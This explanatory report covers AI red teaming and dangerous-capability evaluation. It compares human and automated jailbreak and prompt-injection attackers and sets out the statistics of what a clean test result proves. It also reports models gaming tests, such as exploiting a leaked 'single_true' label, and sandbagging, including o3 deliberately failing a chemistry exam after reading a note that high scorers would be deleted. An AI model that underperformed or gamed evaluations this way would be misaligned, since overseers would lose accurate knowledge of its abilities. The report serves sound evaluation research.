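Human attackers outperformed automated attacks in *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), which tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Most of these defences had originally been reported to stop almost all attacks. Attacks adapted to each defence got past most of them more than 90% of the time.

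People and software attempted the same task in 29 of the scenarios. At least one of the more than 500 participants in an online contest succeeded in every scenario. A search program that revised its most promising attempts up to 800 times succeeded in 69% of them, and a standard fixed attack succeeded in none.

The 100% overstates people's advantage because it combines the successes of hundreds of people and compares them with a single run of the program. The best individual who tried all 29 scenarios succeeded in 75%, about two scenarios more than the program, and the other two people who tried them all did worse than the program. If every run had an independent 69% chance in each scenario, three runs would together have beaten 97% of them, though some scenarios are probably so hard that every run would fail.

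*The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (Mulla, Dawson and colleagues, 2025) found that automated attacks succeeded more often than manual ones. It covers 1,674 users of a website where people try to break protected AI models. Users who automated at least some of their attempts at a challenge eventually solved it 69.5% of the time, compared with 47.6% for those who worked by hand. But users chose their own methods, and those who could write a script may have been better attackers anyway. Automated sessions also averaged 59 times as many attempts as manual ones. One succeeded on its 614th attempt, long after most people would have given up. When manual attacks succeeded, they were usually faster than successful automated ones.

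The most lopsided result comes from OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026), which describes an automated attacker that learned by trying to break a varied group of models while those models learned to resist it. Wallace (2026), in *GPT-Red*, calls this the largest documented safety training run for a language model. OpenAI then tested the attacker on public contest scenarios it hadn't trained on. Against GPT-5.1, the attacker succeeded in 84% of the scenarios and people succeeded in 13%.

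OpenAI did not say in its announcement how many attempts either side made. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes the original contest, in which 464 people divided their time among 13 models and could choose which scenarios to try. If the 13% comes from that contest, as OpenAI's description suggests, it partly reflects how thinly people spread their effort. But the gap of 71 percentage points is probably too large to be explained by that alone.

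GPT-Red also weakens the argument that only people invent new kinds of attack. Nasr and colleagues saw no completely new strategies in their search program's attacks, but an early version of GPT-Red found a new class of attack that worked on GPT-5.1 at least 95% of the time. OpenAI still uses human testers, and says that they and GPT-Red each find attacks that the other misses.

An automated attacker becomes a less useful test once a developer has trained its models to resist it. In OpenAI's tests based on GPT-Red, about 0.2% of hidden instructions fooled GPT-6 Astra, which would give an attacker roughly a 3% chance of succeeding within 15 independent attempts. Attacks selected from Gray Swan's public contests had an 8.5% chance of succeeding within 15 attempts. The comparison is rough because the scenarios differed, but it suggests that the contests exposed weaknesses that GPT-Red's attacks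 did not fully cover.

OpenAI's automated search found new jailbreaks that worked on many different requests to Astra, while four outside companies found none that met OpenAI's criteria for severity. The companies used both people and software, so this wasn't a comparison between the two. OpenAI's search also had access to Astra's private reasoning and the internal rules for its safeguards, while the companies learned only which layer of protection had blocked them. Part of OpenAI's search used an estimated 200,000 hours of chip time just to run the model under attack.

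### What carries over to dangerous capabilities

A fixed test can understate a model's capabilities, just as it can understate a safeguard's weaknesses. For example, a benchmark may allow too few attempts or reward only one way of solving a problem.

The relative scores of people and software at attacking safeguards don't carry over to capability testing. Someone attacking a safeguard has a goal that the organisers chose in advance, and can usually tell at once whether the attack worked. That is why GPT-Red could learn by trial and error. A capability tester may first have to work out which ability to look for, and may have no automatic way to recognise it. Testers also don't need to trick a helpful-only model, so knowledge of virology or operating systems matters more than skill at jailbreaking.

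A successful jailbreak shows that a model will give a forbidden answer, but the answer may be useless. In *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) criticize red-teaming exercises for stopping as soon as harmful content appears and rarely checking what people could have done with ordinary tools. They recommend also testing the model alone in uplift trials, to show whether the people using it contributed anything or only passed on its answers.

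One comparison did involve a dangerous capability. *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Ho, 2025) had ten professionals and several AI agents look for flaws in a university network of about 8,000 computers. A new agent called ARTEMIS found nine real flaws and beat nine of the ten professionals. Some versions cost $18 an hour, compared with $60 for a professional. But 18% of its reports (about two out of 11) were wrong, and the agents generally raised more false alarms than people did. Existing agents did worse than most of the professionals, so testing only those would have underestimated what AI could do.

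That study shows who was better at hacking, not who is better at discovering that a model can hack. None of these studies measured sensitivity directly by giving people and software a model with a known dangerous capability and counting how often each found it. Without such an experiment, the argument that experts catch what software misses depends on individual cases.

### Right answers for the wrong reasons

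OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra describes two cases where reading what a model did changed how its score should be interpreted. The first is from ExploitBench, a hacking benchmark on which Astra scored 100%. In each task, the model is given a known flaw in the V8 browser engine and the patch that fixed it, and must produce a working attack. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the given flaw, then recalled a different known flaw in V8 and used that to run its own code.

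ExploitBench gives full marks if a model manages to run code in any of five attempts, so this attempt earned Astra a perfect score on the task. The score overstated Astra's skill at turning an unfamiliar flaw into an attack. It was still evidence of hacking ability, because a criminal could use an old flaw to attack out-of-date software. Astra also did well on OpenAI's newer version of the test, which used only recent flaws.

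In the other case, a model taking a biology test had to pick which of five similar proteins would bind to a target. Only one did, but the instructions didn't give the number. Some unfinished versions of the model worked out that there was only one because a setting in the test's computing environment had an identifier containing "single_true".

A small leak like this can raise a model's score substantially. If a correct answer must name exactly the right proteins, a model guessing among all possible combinations would be right about 3% of the time. If the leak reveals that only one protein is correct, the model could reach 20% by guessing, with no more knowledge of biology. OpenAI had set its indicative threshold at 30%.

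The finished Astra scored 0%, so the leak didn't inflate its result. But a model that picked one protein at random every time would have scored about 20%. The zero may reflect how Astra answered more than what it knew. OpenAI has retired the test, partly because of the leak.

OpenAI says that analysis of the transcripts revealed the leak, but it doesn't say how much of the reading was done by people. Software can do some of this work. In ExploitGym, another hacking benchmark, an AI judge confirms that each successful attack used the intended flaw, which would have caught the ExploitBench case. For another benchmark, SEC-bench Pro, OpenAI found that the public grader couldn't reliably trace the cause of a crash, so OpenAI had an AI agent do it.

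But AI judges also make mistakes, and one that looked only for the intended flaw wouldn't have noticed a revealing label. Nasr and colleagues warn that the kinds of tricks that fool models can also fool the automatic graders that score them. The researchers checked all their successful attacks by hand and used human judges to settle appeals when the contest's automatic scoring went wrong.

Most documented corrections by human experts made a model look less capable. Human reviewers cut METR's estimate for GPT-5.4 by more than half, and OpenAI's experts noticed that Astra's first browser attack had faced an easier target than the public version. Both are good examples of experts removing false alarms, but there is less evidence that experts find capabilities that automated tests miss. The best example is probably Astra's attack on the official browser, which went beyond what a saturated benchmark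 could show. The experts contributed by choosing a harder target and checking the result.

### Can experts judge a model that beats them?

Besides cost, another argument against relying on people is that their skill varies widely. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports that 4,508 people took part in a contest in November 2026 and sent 5.7 million messages, but only 1,179 of them, or 26%, got past a model's safeguards. A company that picked five entrants at random would have had a 22% chance of choosing nobody who succeeded. Professionals should do better, but there are few of them, and in biosecurity they disagree substantially about how much danger AI adds.

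Models now outscore most experts on some tests, including SecureBio's practical virology test. But on a test of correcting errors in published laboratory procedures, Astra scored 41%, below the 54% that OpenAI uses to represent a strong expert.

Defenders of human testing reply that people must still choose what to look for and judge whether a result is real. Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) offer some evidence on the first point in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*. They ran 22,500 automated attacks with the same attacking model and method, varying only the instructions. Attacks succeeded more often when the instructions described the harm very generally or very specifically than when the description fell in between. They also succeeded more often when the instructions included examples, and less often when they included explicit definitions of harm.

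The instructions given to an automated attacker therefore affect what it finds, but the experiment doesn't show that a human has to write them. A language model produced all 45 sets by rewriting five that people had used in real exercises. People have a stronger claim to decide which harms are serious enough to test for, because that depends partly on values, which a high score in virology doesn't measure.

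The argument about judging results depends on how much easier it is to check an answer than to produce one. In cybersecurity, checking is often much easier, because someone who couldn't have written an attack can still run it to see whether it works.

Biology is harder, but a group of experts can judge a model that outscores every one of them. Virologists wrote and reviewed SecureBio's questions, which other virologists mostly got wrong. Each question writer knew the answers in her own specialty, even if she would have done badly on the rest. Unpublished laboratory results can also be used to test a model on questions that no expert could have answered before the experiment.

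Neither method works for a new idea that nobody can safely test. SecureBio's experts couldn't determine whether Astra's top-scoring plan for getting past DNA suppliers' checks would work. A stronger model's plan would be even harder to judge. An expert might approve a step that would fail. She might also reject a workable step because it was unfamiliar, which would hide a real danger.

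## How much has been covered, and what does finding nothing prove?

Experts can only judge what a test brings up. If a team never asks a model about some kind of attack, its report looks as clean as if it had tested that attack for a week and found nothing. The value of a clean report depends on how much the team tested and how likely it was to notice a dangerous capability where it did look.

### A share of what?

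Nobody has a complete list of the ways to misuse a model, so a red team can't calculate what share of them it has covered. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025) nevertheless describes the main aim of AI red teaming as a comprehensive view of a system's "harm surface". In practice, testers work from the routes they know, such as a familiar virus or a break-in at a company, and from the stages an attacker would have to get through on each route. The grid below shows what an imaginary team did with three routes.

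| Route | Planning | Getting materials or a way in | Making it work | Avoiding detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known virus | Tested, help found | Tested, nothing found | Touched | Empty |
| Toxic chemical | Tested, nothing found | Touched | Empty | Empty |
| Company network | Tested, help found | Tested, help found | Touched | Empty |

"Tested" means that suitable experts worked on the cell long enough that they would probably have noticed real help, so finding nothing there is evidence about the model. "Touched" means that they only asked a few questions. Nobody looked for help with avoiding detection, so the team could truthfully write that it found none, but an empty cell is no evidence either way.

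This team properly tested five of the 12 cells, so its coverage is 42%. Including cells it only touched would raise that to 67%. Some published measures are looser still. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) measures coverage by how many of six threat categories its attacks "activated", so one finding in each category would presumably score 100%.

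The grid also leaves out the type of user, their tools and their language. Adding three types of user, two sets of tools and five languages would turn the 12 cells into 360. SecureBio had 15 working days with GPT-6.2 Astra, so a single tester working eight hours a day could have given each cell 20 minutes.

Spelda and Stritecky (2025), in *Security practices in AI development*, argue that testing can never cover everything and so can't guarantee safety. They compare language models with ordinary software. A program with 30 yes-or-no branches can have more than a billion paths through it, too many to try one by one, and a language model accepts any text. Their conclusion is right, but a red team can still learn something without trying every path, because many cases overlap. If a helpful-only model can't plan a break-in for an expert who asks in English, it is unlikely to manage it for a novice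 who asks in Portuguese.

Majumdar and colleagues note that most testing is still in English. This gap probably matters more for safeguards than for capability red teaming, since a model may refuse a request in one language and grant it in another. Majumdar and colleagues also write that most AI experts fail to consider insiders, which is a more serious omission for capability red teaming. A laboratory worker or a system administrator already has the access and skills that other attackers lack, so a model might only need to help with one remaining step.

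Testers often have to guess what users are like. *Organization Matters* (2025) reports interviews with 15 red teamers, few of whom had drawn on research about users when deciding which harms to look for.

Some cells also matter more than others. An attacker needs only one route that works, so a team could fill 11 of the 12 cells and still miss the one that mattered. But the attacker has to get through every stage of a route. If a model gives no help at a stage that stops most people, that one finding is evidence about much of the row. Planners therefore look for bottlenecks, and choosing the wrong one can seriously mislead them about the risk.

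The 2026 tests also did not cover some capabilities, such as hiding from security staff on UK AISI's Zero Energy network and helping a trained biologist with lab work.

Poor coverage limits sensitivity. Suppose a team properly tests 60% of the places where a dangerous capability might show up, and notices 80% of what is in those places. Its overall sensitivity is 48%, and even perfect testers couldn't raise it above 60% without searching more places.

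### The team and its brief

Two red-teaming exercises can cover very different topics without anyone having planned it. *STAR* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2024) compared a Google DeepMind exercise, in which 225 people held 8,360 conversations with a model, with earlier exercises by Anthropic and at DEF CON. It sampled up to 4,000 conversations from each and sorted them by topic. Requests for help with malicious acts made up 21% of the Anthropic sample but about 1% of the other two. Maths problems made up 9% of the DEF CON sample and almost none of the other two.

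The Google DeepMind testers chose their own topics, but a program gave them narrow instructions about which rule to get the model to break, how hard to push, what kind of use to imitate and, in some cases, which group of people to target. Anthropic and DEF CON had given their testers more freedom, but Weidinger and colleagues found that those testers clustered too, in areas that the organisers hadn't named as their main targets. The exercises also differed in their models, dates and participants, so the comparison isn't a controlled experiment. Weidinger and colleagues also concede that narrow instructions may hinder specialists, on whom capability red teaming relies most.

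The same exercise tested whether it matters who the testers are. For conversations about hate speech and stereotypes, raters from the targeted group judged that the model had broken the rules in 45% of cases. Raters from other groups did so in 30% or 39% of cases (the paper gives both figures). But attackers from the targeted group were not significantly better at getting the model to break the rules. In this case, the choice of raters affected the results more than the choice of attackers. Something similar may be true of weapons, where Anthropic's three chemists disagreed sharply about Mythos 5.1.

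Kennedy and colleagues want to widen coverage by bringing in the public. They describe an American exercise that enrolled 457 people, and another that spanned nine countries and languages. The participants didn't work for the developer and could notice harms its staff had never thought of. However, the American participants were trying to get bad advice out of a meal planner and spoilers out of a film guide. Since it isn't safe to give a crowd a helpful-only model, testing for dangerous capabilities will probably remain the work of small teams with a narrower range of backgrounds.

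The written brief also affects what gets covered. Feffer and colleagues reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods and found that their instructions differed in 13 ways. The instructions ranged from one sentence to more than 500 words, and the time allowed ranged from half an hour to two weeks. In the researchers' simulated attacks, changing the type of harm named in the instructions shifted the odds of success by a factor of about 1.24 on average, compared with about 1.31 for switching the target model. They conclude that coverage is "a design decision rather than a discovery", and that an exercise can't certify the absence of harms that participants weren't told to look for.

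Their attackers were AI models, and part of the effect came from refusals. Against GLM-5.2, a well-guarded model, 13.9% of attacks succeeded when the instructions named physical harm in general, compared with about 5% when they named a particular kind. A helpful-only model wouldn't refuse, so capability testers might see a smaller or different effect. The broader point about scope still applies to them, because an expert asked to test one area, such as viruses, will spend the available time on that area.

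The length of the conversation can matter too. In *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, Li, Han and colleagues (2024) report that about 92% of their human testers' successful jailbreaks on the main benchmark took more than one turn. A test limited to one turn would probably have missed many of them.

Graders may disagree about what a test found even when they judge the same answers. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026) compares eight methods of judging harmfulness on identical outputs. The choice of method and cut-off changed the success rate and, in one comparison, changed which of two models looked more robust. The same test can therefore miss a successful attack if the grader is lenient, or raise a false alarm if the grader is strict.

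### What a run of failures proves

Bengio and colleagues caution that finding no risks doesn't mean the risks are low. Evaluators can use statistics to estimate how low they might be, at least in simple cases.

Suppose a model has a probability p of doing something dangerous on each try by a tester, and the tries are independent. The chance of at least one success in n tries is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is one in 500 and a team tries 500 times, that chance is 63%. The team should see one success on average, but it has a 37% chance of seeing none and reporting that the model can't do it.

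The same formula gives the largest p that would still leave a 5% chance of n failures in a row. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 5% and solving for p gives approximately 3/n. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, credits this "rule of three" to Hanley and Lippman-Hand, who published it in 1983. After 300 failures, a tester can say with 95% confidence that p is no more than about 1%.

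The true success rate may be zero, but if it were 1% per attempt, someone who tried another 300 times would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. The red team's 300 failures therefore don't rule out that an attacker who tried as many times would almost certainly succeed.

The rarer a behaviour is, the more prompts it takes to detect. Kaur calculates that keeping the chance of wrongly passing a model below 5% takes 299 prompts if the model misbehaves once in 100 tries, 2,995 if once in 1,000, and almost 300,000 if once in 100,000. The largest of the eight public test suites in Kaur's review has 2,100 prompts. A clean result on a suite of that size is good evidence that a behaviour isn't common, but it does little to rule out a rare one.

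A rare success matters more when failed attempts take the attacker little time or effort. Someone who wants a working exploit can run a model all night and test each result automatically, so one success in 1,000 may be enough. One correct protocol in 1,000 is much less useful to someone who would need weeks in a laboratory to find out which one it was. The same run of 300 failed red-team attempts is therefore more reassuring in biology than in hacking.

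All of this assumes independent tries, but test prompts usually aren't independent. Writers often produce them in families with similar wording, and a model that handles one prompt in a family well tends to handle the others well too. A standard correction divides the number of prompts by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the size of each family and ρ is the correlation within it. With families of 25 and a correlation of only 0.1, the divisor is 3.4. The 300 prompts then count as about 88 independent ones, and the upper bound rises from 1% to 3.4%. Kaur treats this correction as rough, but it does move the bound in the right direction.

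Expert red teaming fits the assumption much less well, because an expert chooses each question based on the last answer. By Kaur's reckoning, a hundred such questions therefore make up one trial, and the three experts who questioned GPT-5.5 for SecureBio would count as three trials. The rule of three is inaccurate for so few trials, so the bound has to be calculated exactly. If three experts all find nothing, the upper bound on the chance that another expert like them would find something is 63%. With ten experts it is still 26%.

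Kaur's argument also provides the best defence of small expert teams, which it seems to make nearly worthless. The value of finding nothing depends on how much more often the search flags a dangerous model than a safe one. If an expert campaign flags 90% of dangerous models and 10% of safe ones, finding nothing cuts the odds that the model is dangerous to a ninth of what they were. A fixed benchmark looking for a one-in-1,000 behaviour would need about 4,400 prompts to achieve the same reduction. But if the campaign flagged 85% of safe models instead of 10%, finding nothing would cut the odds by only a third.

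Kaur invented those rates as an illustration, and nobody knows the real ones for any expert team. They still show why a high success rate is weak evidence of a red team's skill, since a team that reports danger everywhere would also have one.

### Estimating what nobody has found

When testers find some problems, they can use the pattern of their findings to estimate roughly how many remain. Suppose two teams search separately. One finds 20 problems, the other finds 15, and six appear on both lists. The second team found six of the first team's 20, or 30%. If its 15 findings are also 30% of all the problems, there are about 50 in total. The teams found 29 different problems between them, so about 21 remain unseen.

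Software engineers borrowed this method from ecologists, who use it to estimate the size of animal populations. *Vulnerability Forecasting* (2020) describes one version, in which reviewers find flaws in a program, leave them unfixed, and count how many a second group also finds. For AI models, red teams could count ways around a safeguard, or tasks on which the model gave real help.

The estimate is sensitive to small changes in the overlap. It would be 75 if the teams had four problems in common instead of six, and about 38 if they had eight. A more serious problem is that experts share blind spots. Two teams of virologists with the same training will tend to find the same easy problems and miss the same hard ones. If that raised the overlap to 12, the formula would give a total of 25, with only two unseen, so the teams' similarity would make their search look more complete than it was.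 A team of virologists and a team of chemists would hardly overlap, and the formula would give a total that was far too high.

The method also assumes that the number of problems is fixed. Spring (2023), in *An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems*, sees no reason to doubt that undiscovered software flaws are "essentially unlimited in practice". If the same is true of ways to misuse a model, "about 50" is only the number that two teams of this kind could find with this much effort, and a cleverer attacker would find more.

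Another estimate needs only one set of reports. If a team files 40 reports, and 12 of them describe problems that appear in no other report, the estimated chance that the next report will describe something new is 12 divided by 40, or 30%. The reasoning is that if many problems have turned up only once, there are probably many more that haven't turned up yet. The method is called Good-Turing estimation. According to I. J. Good, his colleague Alan Turing devised it while breaking Enigma codes in the Second World War.

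*An Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect* (Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas, 2026) recommends this figure to software developers deciding whether to release a product, and shows that on average it errs on the side of caution. It works for beta testing because each report comes, in effect, from a randomly chosen user. It also requires a count of every encounter with a problem, including repeats. A red team that lists each problem only once will get an estimate of 100%, however thorough it was.

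When testing for dangerous capabilities, a rare problem can matter as much as a common one, because a determined attacker will go looking for it. Obscure defects are less of a worry in ordinary software, where few users run into them. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas point out that ten defects behind an obscure menu threaten fewer users than one defect on the sign-in screen.

An estimate can also fall simply because a team has run out of ideas. *STADS* (2018) applies Turing's method to fuzzing, in which a program feeds software automatically generated inputs, and uses it to put an upper limit on the chance that an error remains after a run that finds none. The limit covers only errors that the fuzzer could have reached. Similarly, a biology team whose reports have become repetitive may have nearly exhausted its own approach and learned nothing about routes it never considered.

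### Learning from near misses

The rule of three treats every failed attempt alike, although some questions come much closer than others to getting a dangerous answer. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) measures how close each question came and uses this to forecast what will happen when many more people ask.

The researchers start with a sample of questions and estimate how likely the model is to give a particular harmful answer to each one. They can calculate this from the probabilities that the model assigns to words, or estimate it by asking the same question many times. Most of the probabilities are tiny. The researchers then look at the questions with the highest probabilities and at how those highest values rise as the sample gets larger.

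Suppose, for example, that in a sample of 1,000 questions, the most dangerous 1% each have at least a 10⁻⁶ (one in a million) chance of getting a harmful answer from the model, and the most dangerous 0.1% have at least a 10⁻⁴ chance. Going from the worst in 100 to the worst in 1,000 has shrunk the exponent by a third, from 6 to 4. If each further tenfold increase in questions shrinks it by another third, the worst of 10,000 will have an exponent of about 2.7, or a one in 460 chance, and the worst of 100,000 will have a one in 60 chance. A developer could then tell that the model would probably give the harmful answer after release, before anyone had seen it do so.

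The real method fits a straight line to the ten highest-scoring questions. Each question's score is −log(−log p), where p is its probability of success, and the score should rise in proportion to the logarithm of the number of questions. The mathematics comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample.

Jones and colleagues tried the method on Claude models from 2024, with questions about ten dangerous chemicals and nine biological substances. When they used 900 questions to forecast the risk from the worst of 90,000, 86% of the misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk. Across all sample sizes, the method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they make a model look safer than it is. In most of these tests, the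 researchers tracked the probability of one specified sentence or keyword. In a smaller and more realistic test, they sampled full answers and looked for the keyword anywhere in them. In 75% of cases, they correctly forecast whether the worst question would succeed more than half the time.

The method works only if the test questions resemble those that people will ask after release and the people asking don't adapt to the model's answers the way real attackers do. Somebody must also specify the harmful answer in advance. Jones and colleagues checked forecasts for at most about 1,000 times as many questions as they had tested, whereas a popular model gets billions. The method can therefore strengthen the results in a cell of the grid that has already been tested, especially for safeguards, but it can't fill an empty cell.

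Outside testers would also need access to word probabilities, because without them the repeated questioning becomes very expensive. Charnock and colleagues place this access in the second of the three levels they describe.

### What an all-clear is worth

A developer deciding whether to release a model needs to know how likely the model is to have crossed a threshold, given that the red team found nothing. That depends on how often the team detects a real crossing, how often it raises a false alarm, and how likely a crossing seemed before the test.

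If 300 of 1,000 models have crossed the threshold, a team with 70% sensitivity catches 210 and misses 90. If it also raises false alarms for 5% of the other 700, it wrongly flags 35 and clears 665. In all, 755 models get an all-clear, and 90 of them, or about 12%, have crossed the threshold. An all-clear therefore lowers the probability of a crossing from 30% to about 12%, which is useful but far from proof that the model is below the threshold.

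With a sensitivity of 30%, the team misses 210 of the 300. Of the models given an all-clear, 24% have crossed the threshold, so an all-clear after weeks of expert work lowers the probability by only six percentage points. Alarms are more informative, since they are right 86% of the time at the higher sensitivity and 72% at the lower one.

The general formula, which comes from Bayes' theorem, is:

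P(crossed, given an all-clear) = prior × (1 − sensitivity) ÷ [prior × (1 − sensitivity) + (1 − prior) × (1 − false-alarm rate)]

The prior is the probability, before the test, that the model has the dangerous capability. The table shows the probability that remains after the test finds nothing, with the false-alarm rate fixed at 5%.

| Probability before the test | 30% sensitivity | 70% sensitivity | 95% sensitivity |
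|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8% | 3% | 0.6% |
| 30% | 24% | 12% | 2% |
| 60% | 53% | 32% | 7% |

A clean result is less reassuring as models get closer to a threshold. Suppose a model is judged 60% likely to have crossed one, and a red team would detect a crossing 30% of the time. If the team finds nothing, the model is still more likely than not to have crossed. In extreme cases, a clean result would cast doubt on the test itself. OpenAI had already rated GPT-6 Astra as Critical in cybersecurity when UK AISI tested its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, so if the testers had found nothing, they would have had good reason to suspect a fault in the test.

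How low the remaining probability of danger should be depends on how bad each mistake would be. In Kaur's example, a regulator who considers an unsafe release 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay should accept a release only if the odds of danger are below one in 100. Starting from a 30% probability of danger, with a 5% false-alarm rate, a single all-clear would be enough only if the team's sensitivity were at least about 98%. Few people would claim that level of sensitivity for a small group of experts with three weeks to test an unfamiliar model.

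A second team helps less if it shares the first team's blind spots. Suppose there is a 30% chance that a model has a dangerous capability, and two teams each have 70% sensitivity. If they work independently and both find nothing, that chance falls to 4%. But suppose one in five dangerous capabilities is of a kind that nobody in the field would think to test, and each team catches 87.5% of the others. Each team's overall sensitivity is still 70%, but the chance falls only to 8% after both find nothing. More teams from the same field would never find the capabilities that nobody there thinks to test. Someone with a different background might, even if she were a weaker tester overall.

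The sensitivities in these examples are invented because developers seldom measure the real ones. Kaur writes that measuring sensitivity requires a positive control, a model that the organisers know has the capability. According to Kaur, laboratories routinely build such models, but almost none report how often their tests detect the capability, and without that figure readers can't judge how much a clean result proves.

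*Vulnerability Forecasting* mentions inserting flaws into a program to see how many the security team finds. AI developers could test red teams in a similar way. They could plant a known skill in some copies of a model, give the teams both altered and unaltered copies without saying which are which, and count the hits and false alarms. The skill could be harmless, as long as it was about as hard to find as a dangerous one.

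A trial like this would have to be fairly large. If seven of ten teams found the planted skill, the best estimate of sensitivity would be 70%, but the 95% confidence interval would run from 35% to 93%. If a model had a 30% probability of being dangerous before testing, an all-clear would lower that to 23% if sensitivity were 35%, and to 3% if it were 93%.

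## Why might a team fail to bring out a capability that the model has?

A red team can test for the right capabilities, with the right experts, and still find only part of what a model can do. This shortfall is called the elicitation gap. Apart from cases of cheating or lucky guesses, poor testing makes a model look weaker than it is, not stronger. OpenAI calls its capability results for GPT-6 Astra a lower bound, and says that more prompting, extra training, longer runs or different supporting software could reveal more.

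Nobody can measure how far a test score falls short of the model's best performance without already knowing that best performance. Testers can only address the known causes of the shortfall one at a time and see how far the score rises.

### When the model refuses

One of Astra's biology tests shows how much can depend on how testers treat refusals. OpenAI and the consultancy Gryphon Scientific wrote 60 multiple-choice questions about the practical know-how and troubleshooting that someone making a biological weapon would need. OpenAI's indicative threshold is 80%, the score a group of experts gets if their most common answer to each question counts as the group's answer.

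Astra scored 63.33%, well below the threshold, but it had declined to answer many of the questions fully. When OpenAI counted those as correct, the score rose to 90.00%, above the threshold.

Astra refused to answer 16 of the 60 questions and got 38 of the other 44 right. Its score without refusals would have depended on how many of those 16 answers it knew.

| If Astra had answered the 16 questions | Score |
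|---|---|
| All wrongly | 63% |
| By guessing at random | 70% |
| As well as it answered the rest | 86% |
| All correctly | 90% |

Ten correct answers out of the 16 would have been enough to reach 80%, so OpenAI was probably right to treat the test as passed.

The adjusted score counts every refused question as correct, so it is an upper bound only on what the model would have scored without refusals. Better prompts or tools might also have corrected some of the six wrong answers, and the adjustment doesn't allow for that.

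Adjusted scores are also a poor way to compare models, because they rise when a model refuses more questions. A model that refused all 60 questions would get 100%. Astra refused more often than earlier models on some of these tests, and OpenAI attributes the large jumps in its scores mostly to safety training. SecureBio instead leaves refused questions out of the count, which would have given Astra 86% here. That method assumes the refused questions are no harder than the others, which may be wrong if the model refuses the most specialised ones.

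On OpenAI's other three tests of laboratory knowledge, the adjustment added between 4 and 15 points and didn't move Astra across any threshold.

The better remedy is to test a helpful-only model, but the developer then has to train and guard a version that will answer anything. The extra training can also change the model's abilities. OpenAI reports scores for both versions of Astra on three of its tests for the Critical level in biology. The helpful-only version did slightly better on two and slightly worse on the third, and neither came close to a threshold. Refusals therefore don't seem to have hidden much of the model's ability on those tests.

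### Prompts, tools, time and training

A model's score can change with the wording of the instructions, and the effects are hard to predict, so testers try many versions. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, tried sixteen system prompts, the standing instructions that come before a question, on several models. Some prompts that had nothing to do with the task raised scores, and different models responded to different prompts.

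Trying many prompts takes a lot of runs, and picking the best result can cause a false alarm. Suppose a tester tries sixteen equally good prompts, each on a different set of 100 questions, and the model gets half of all such questions right. The best prompt will score about 59% on average, just by luck. The tester has to run that prompt again on new questions to find out whether it helped.

Missing tools can hide a capability completely. A model that could find a software flaw with a debugger may fail to find it without one. Building and checking the harness that gives the model its tools takes engineering time, and the 2026 break-ins showed that a well-equipped model is also harder to contain.

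A short time limit can also make a team miss a capability. GPT-6 Astra needed 29 hours for its first attack on OpenAI's test browser, so a team with a one-day limit would have recorded a failure. Its median successful run on UK AISI's Zero Energy network took 42.6 hours, so the same limit would have turned at least six of its 11 successes into failures. The computing was cheap, but a firm like Irregular can seldom spend days on a single target.

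Extra training can also raise a score. Taylor and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B, an ordinary small model, on a single worked example of a reasoning task, and its accuracy on that kind of task rose by ten percentage points. The model had not been deliberately underperforming, but its original score still understated its ability.

This remedy requires permission and equipment that few outsiders have, as well as a correct example to train on. Taylor and colleagues took their examples from a stronger model, but a team testing the most capable model in the world may have no stronger one to use. A person then has to write the example, and for the most dangerous tasks a correct example would be a working attack or a usable weapons protocol.

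Training can also teach a model something new. In one of the tests, the models played noughts and crosses against a program that always made the same replies. After seeing one winning game, most scored close to 100% by copying the moves. A developer that trained a model on a hacking test might similarly end up measuring what the model had just learned.

Testers may also lack the skill to use what the model offers, though the evidence for this is mostly indirect. In Scale AI's biology trial, the models alone often scored higher than the novices using them. Anthropic dealt with the problem in its crop-disease exercise by pairing each biologist with someone experienced in using language models, though this takes two people where one might have been enough.

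Even a thorough test can go out of date. *When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, a paper from the AI safety group Redwood Research, proposes testing a stand-in at least as dangerous as the model or person it represents, so that the result sets an upper limit on the risk. The paper notes that this limit may not hold if training methods or supporting software improve after the test. This is most serious for models with downloadable weights, because the developer can't take them back.

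### When a model holds back

All these remedies assume that the model performs as well as it can. There is some evidence that models will sandbag, or deliberately perform below their ability. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the policy think tank IAPS, describes a 2025 test in which OpenAI's o3 found a note during a chemistry exam saying that high-scoring models would be deleted. It worked out the right answers and then submitted a failing set. Apollo Research's *All Science Papers* lists sandbagging among the covert behaviours found in tests of leading models from several companies.

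The researchers planted that note, so the o3 test shows that a model can fail on purpose when it has an obvious reason to, but not how often models do so in ordinary testing. OpenAI's own tests in 2026 found that when researchers pushed GPT-6 Astra to underperform, it could do so without being reliably detected.

A model can also underperform without planning to. Taylor and colleagues give the example of a developer that tries to remove dangerous knowledge but only suppresses it. They also warn that training a model not to refuse might teach it to give poor answers instead. A helpful-only model would then appear cooperative while its answers understated its capabilities. A dishonest developer could also train a model to underperform on safety tests.

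To find out whether testers can recover a hidden ability, researchers need a model they know has one. In 2024, Ryan Greenblatt and others studied this with password-locked models, which they trained to do badly unless the prompt contained a particular password. The password let the researchers confirm that the ability was still there, and they could then see whether training brought it out without the password.

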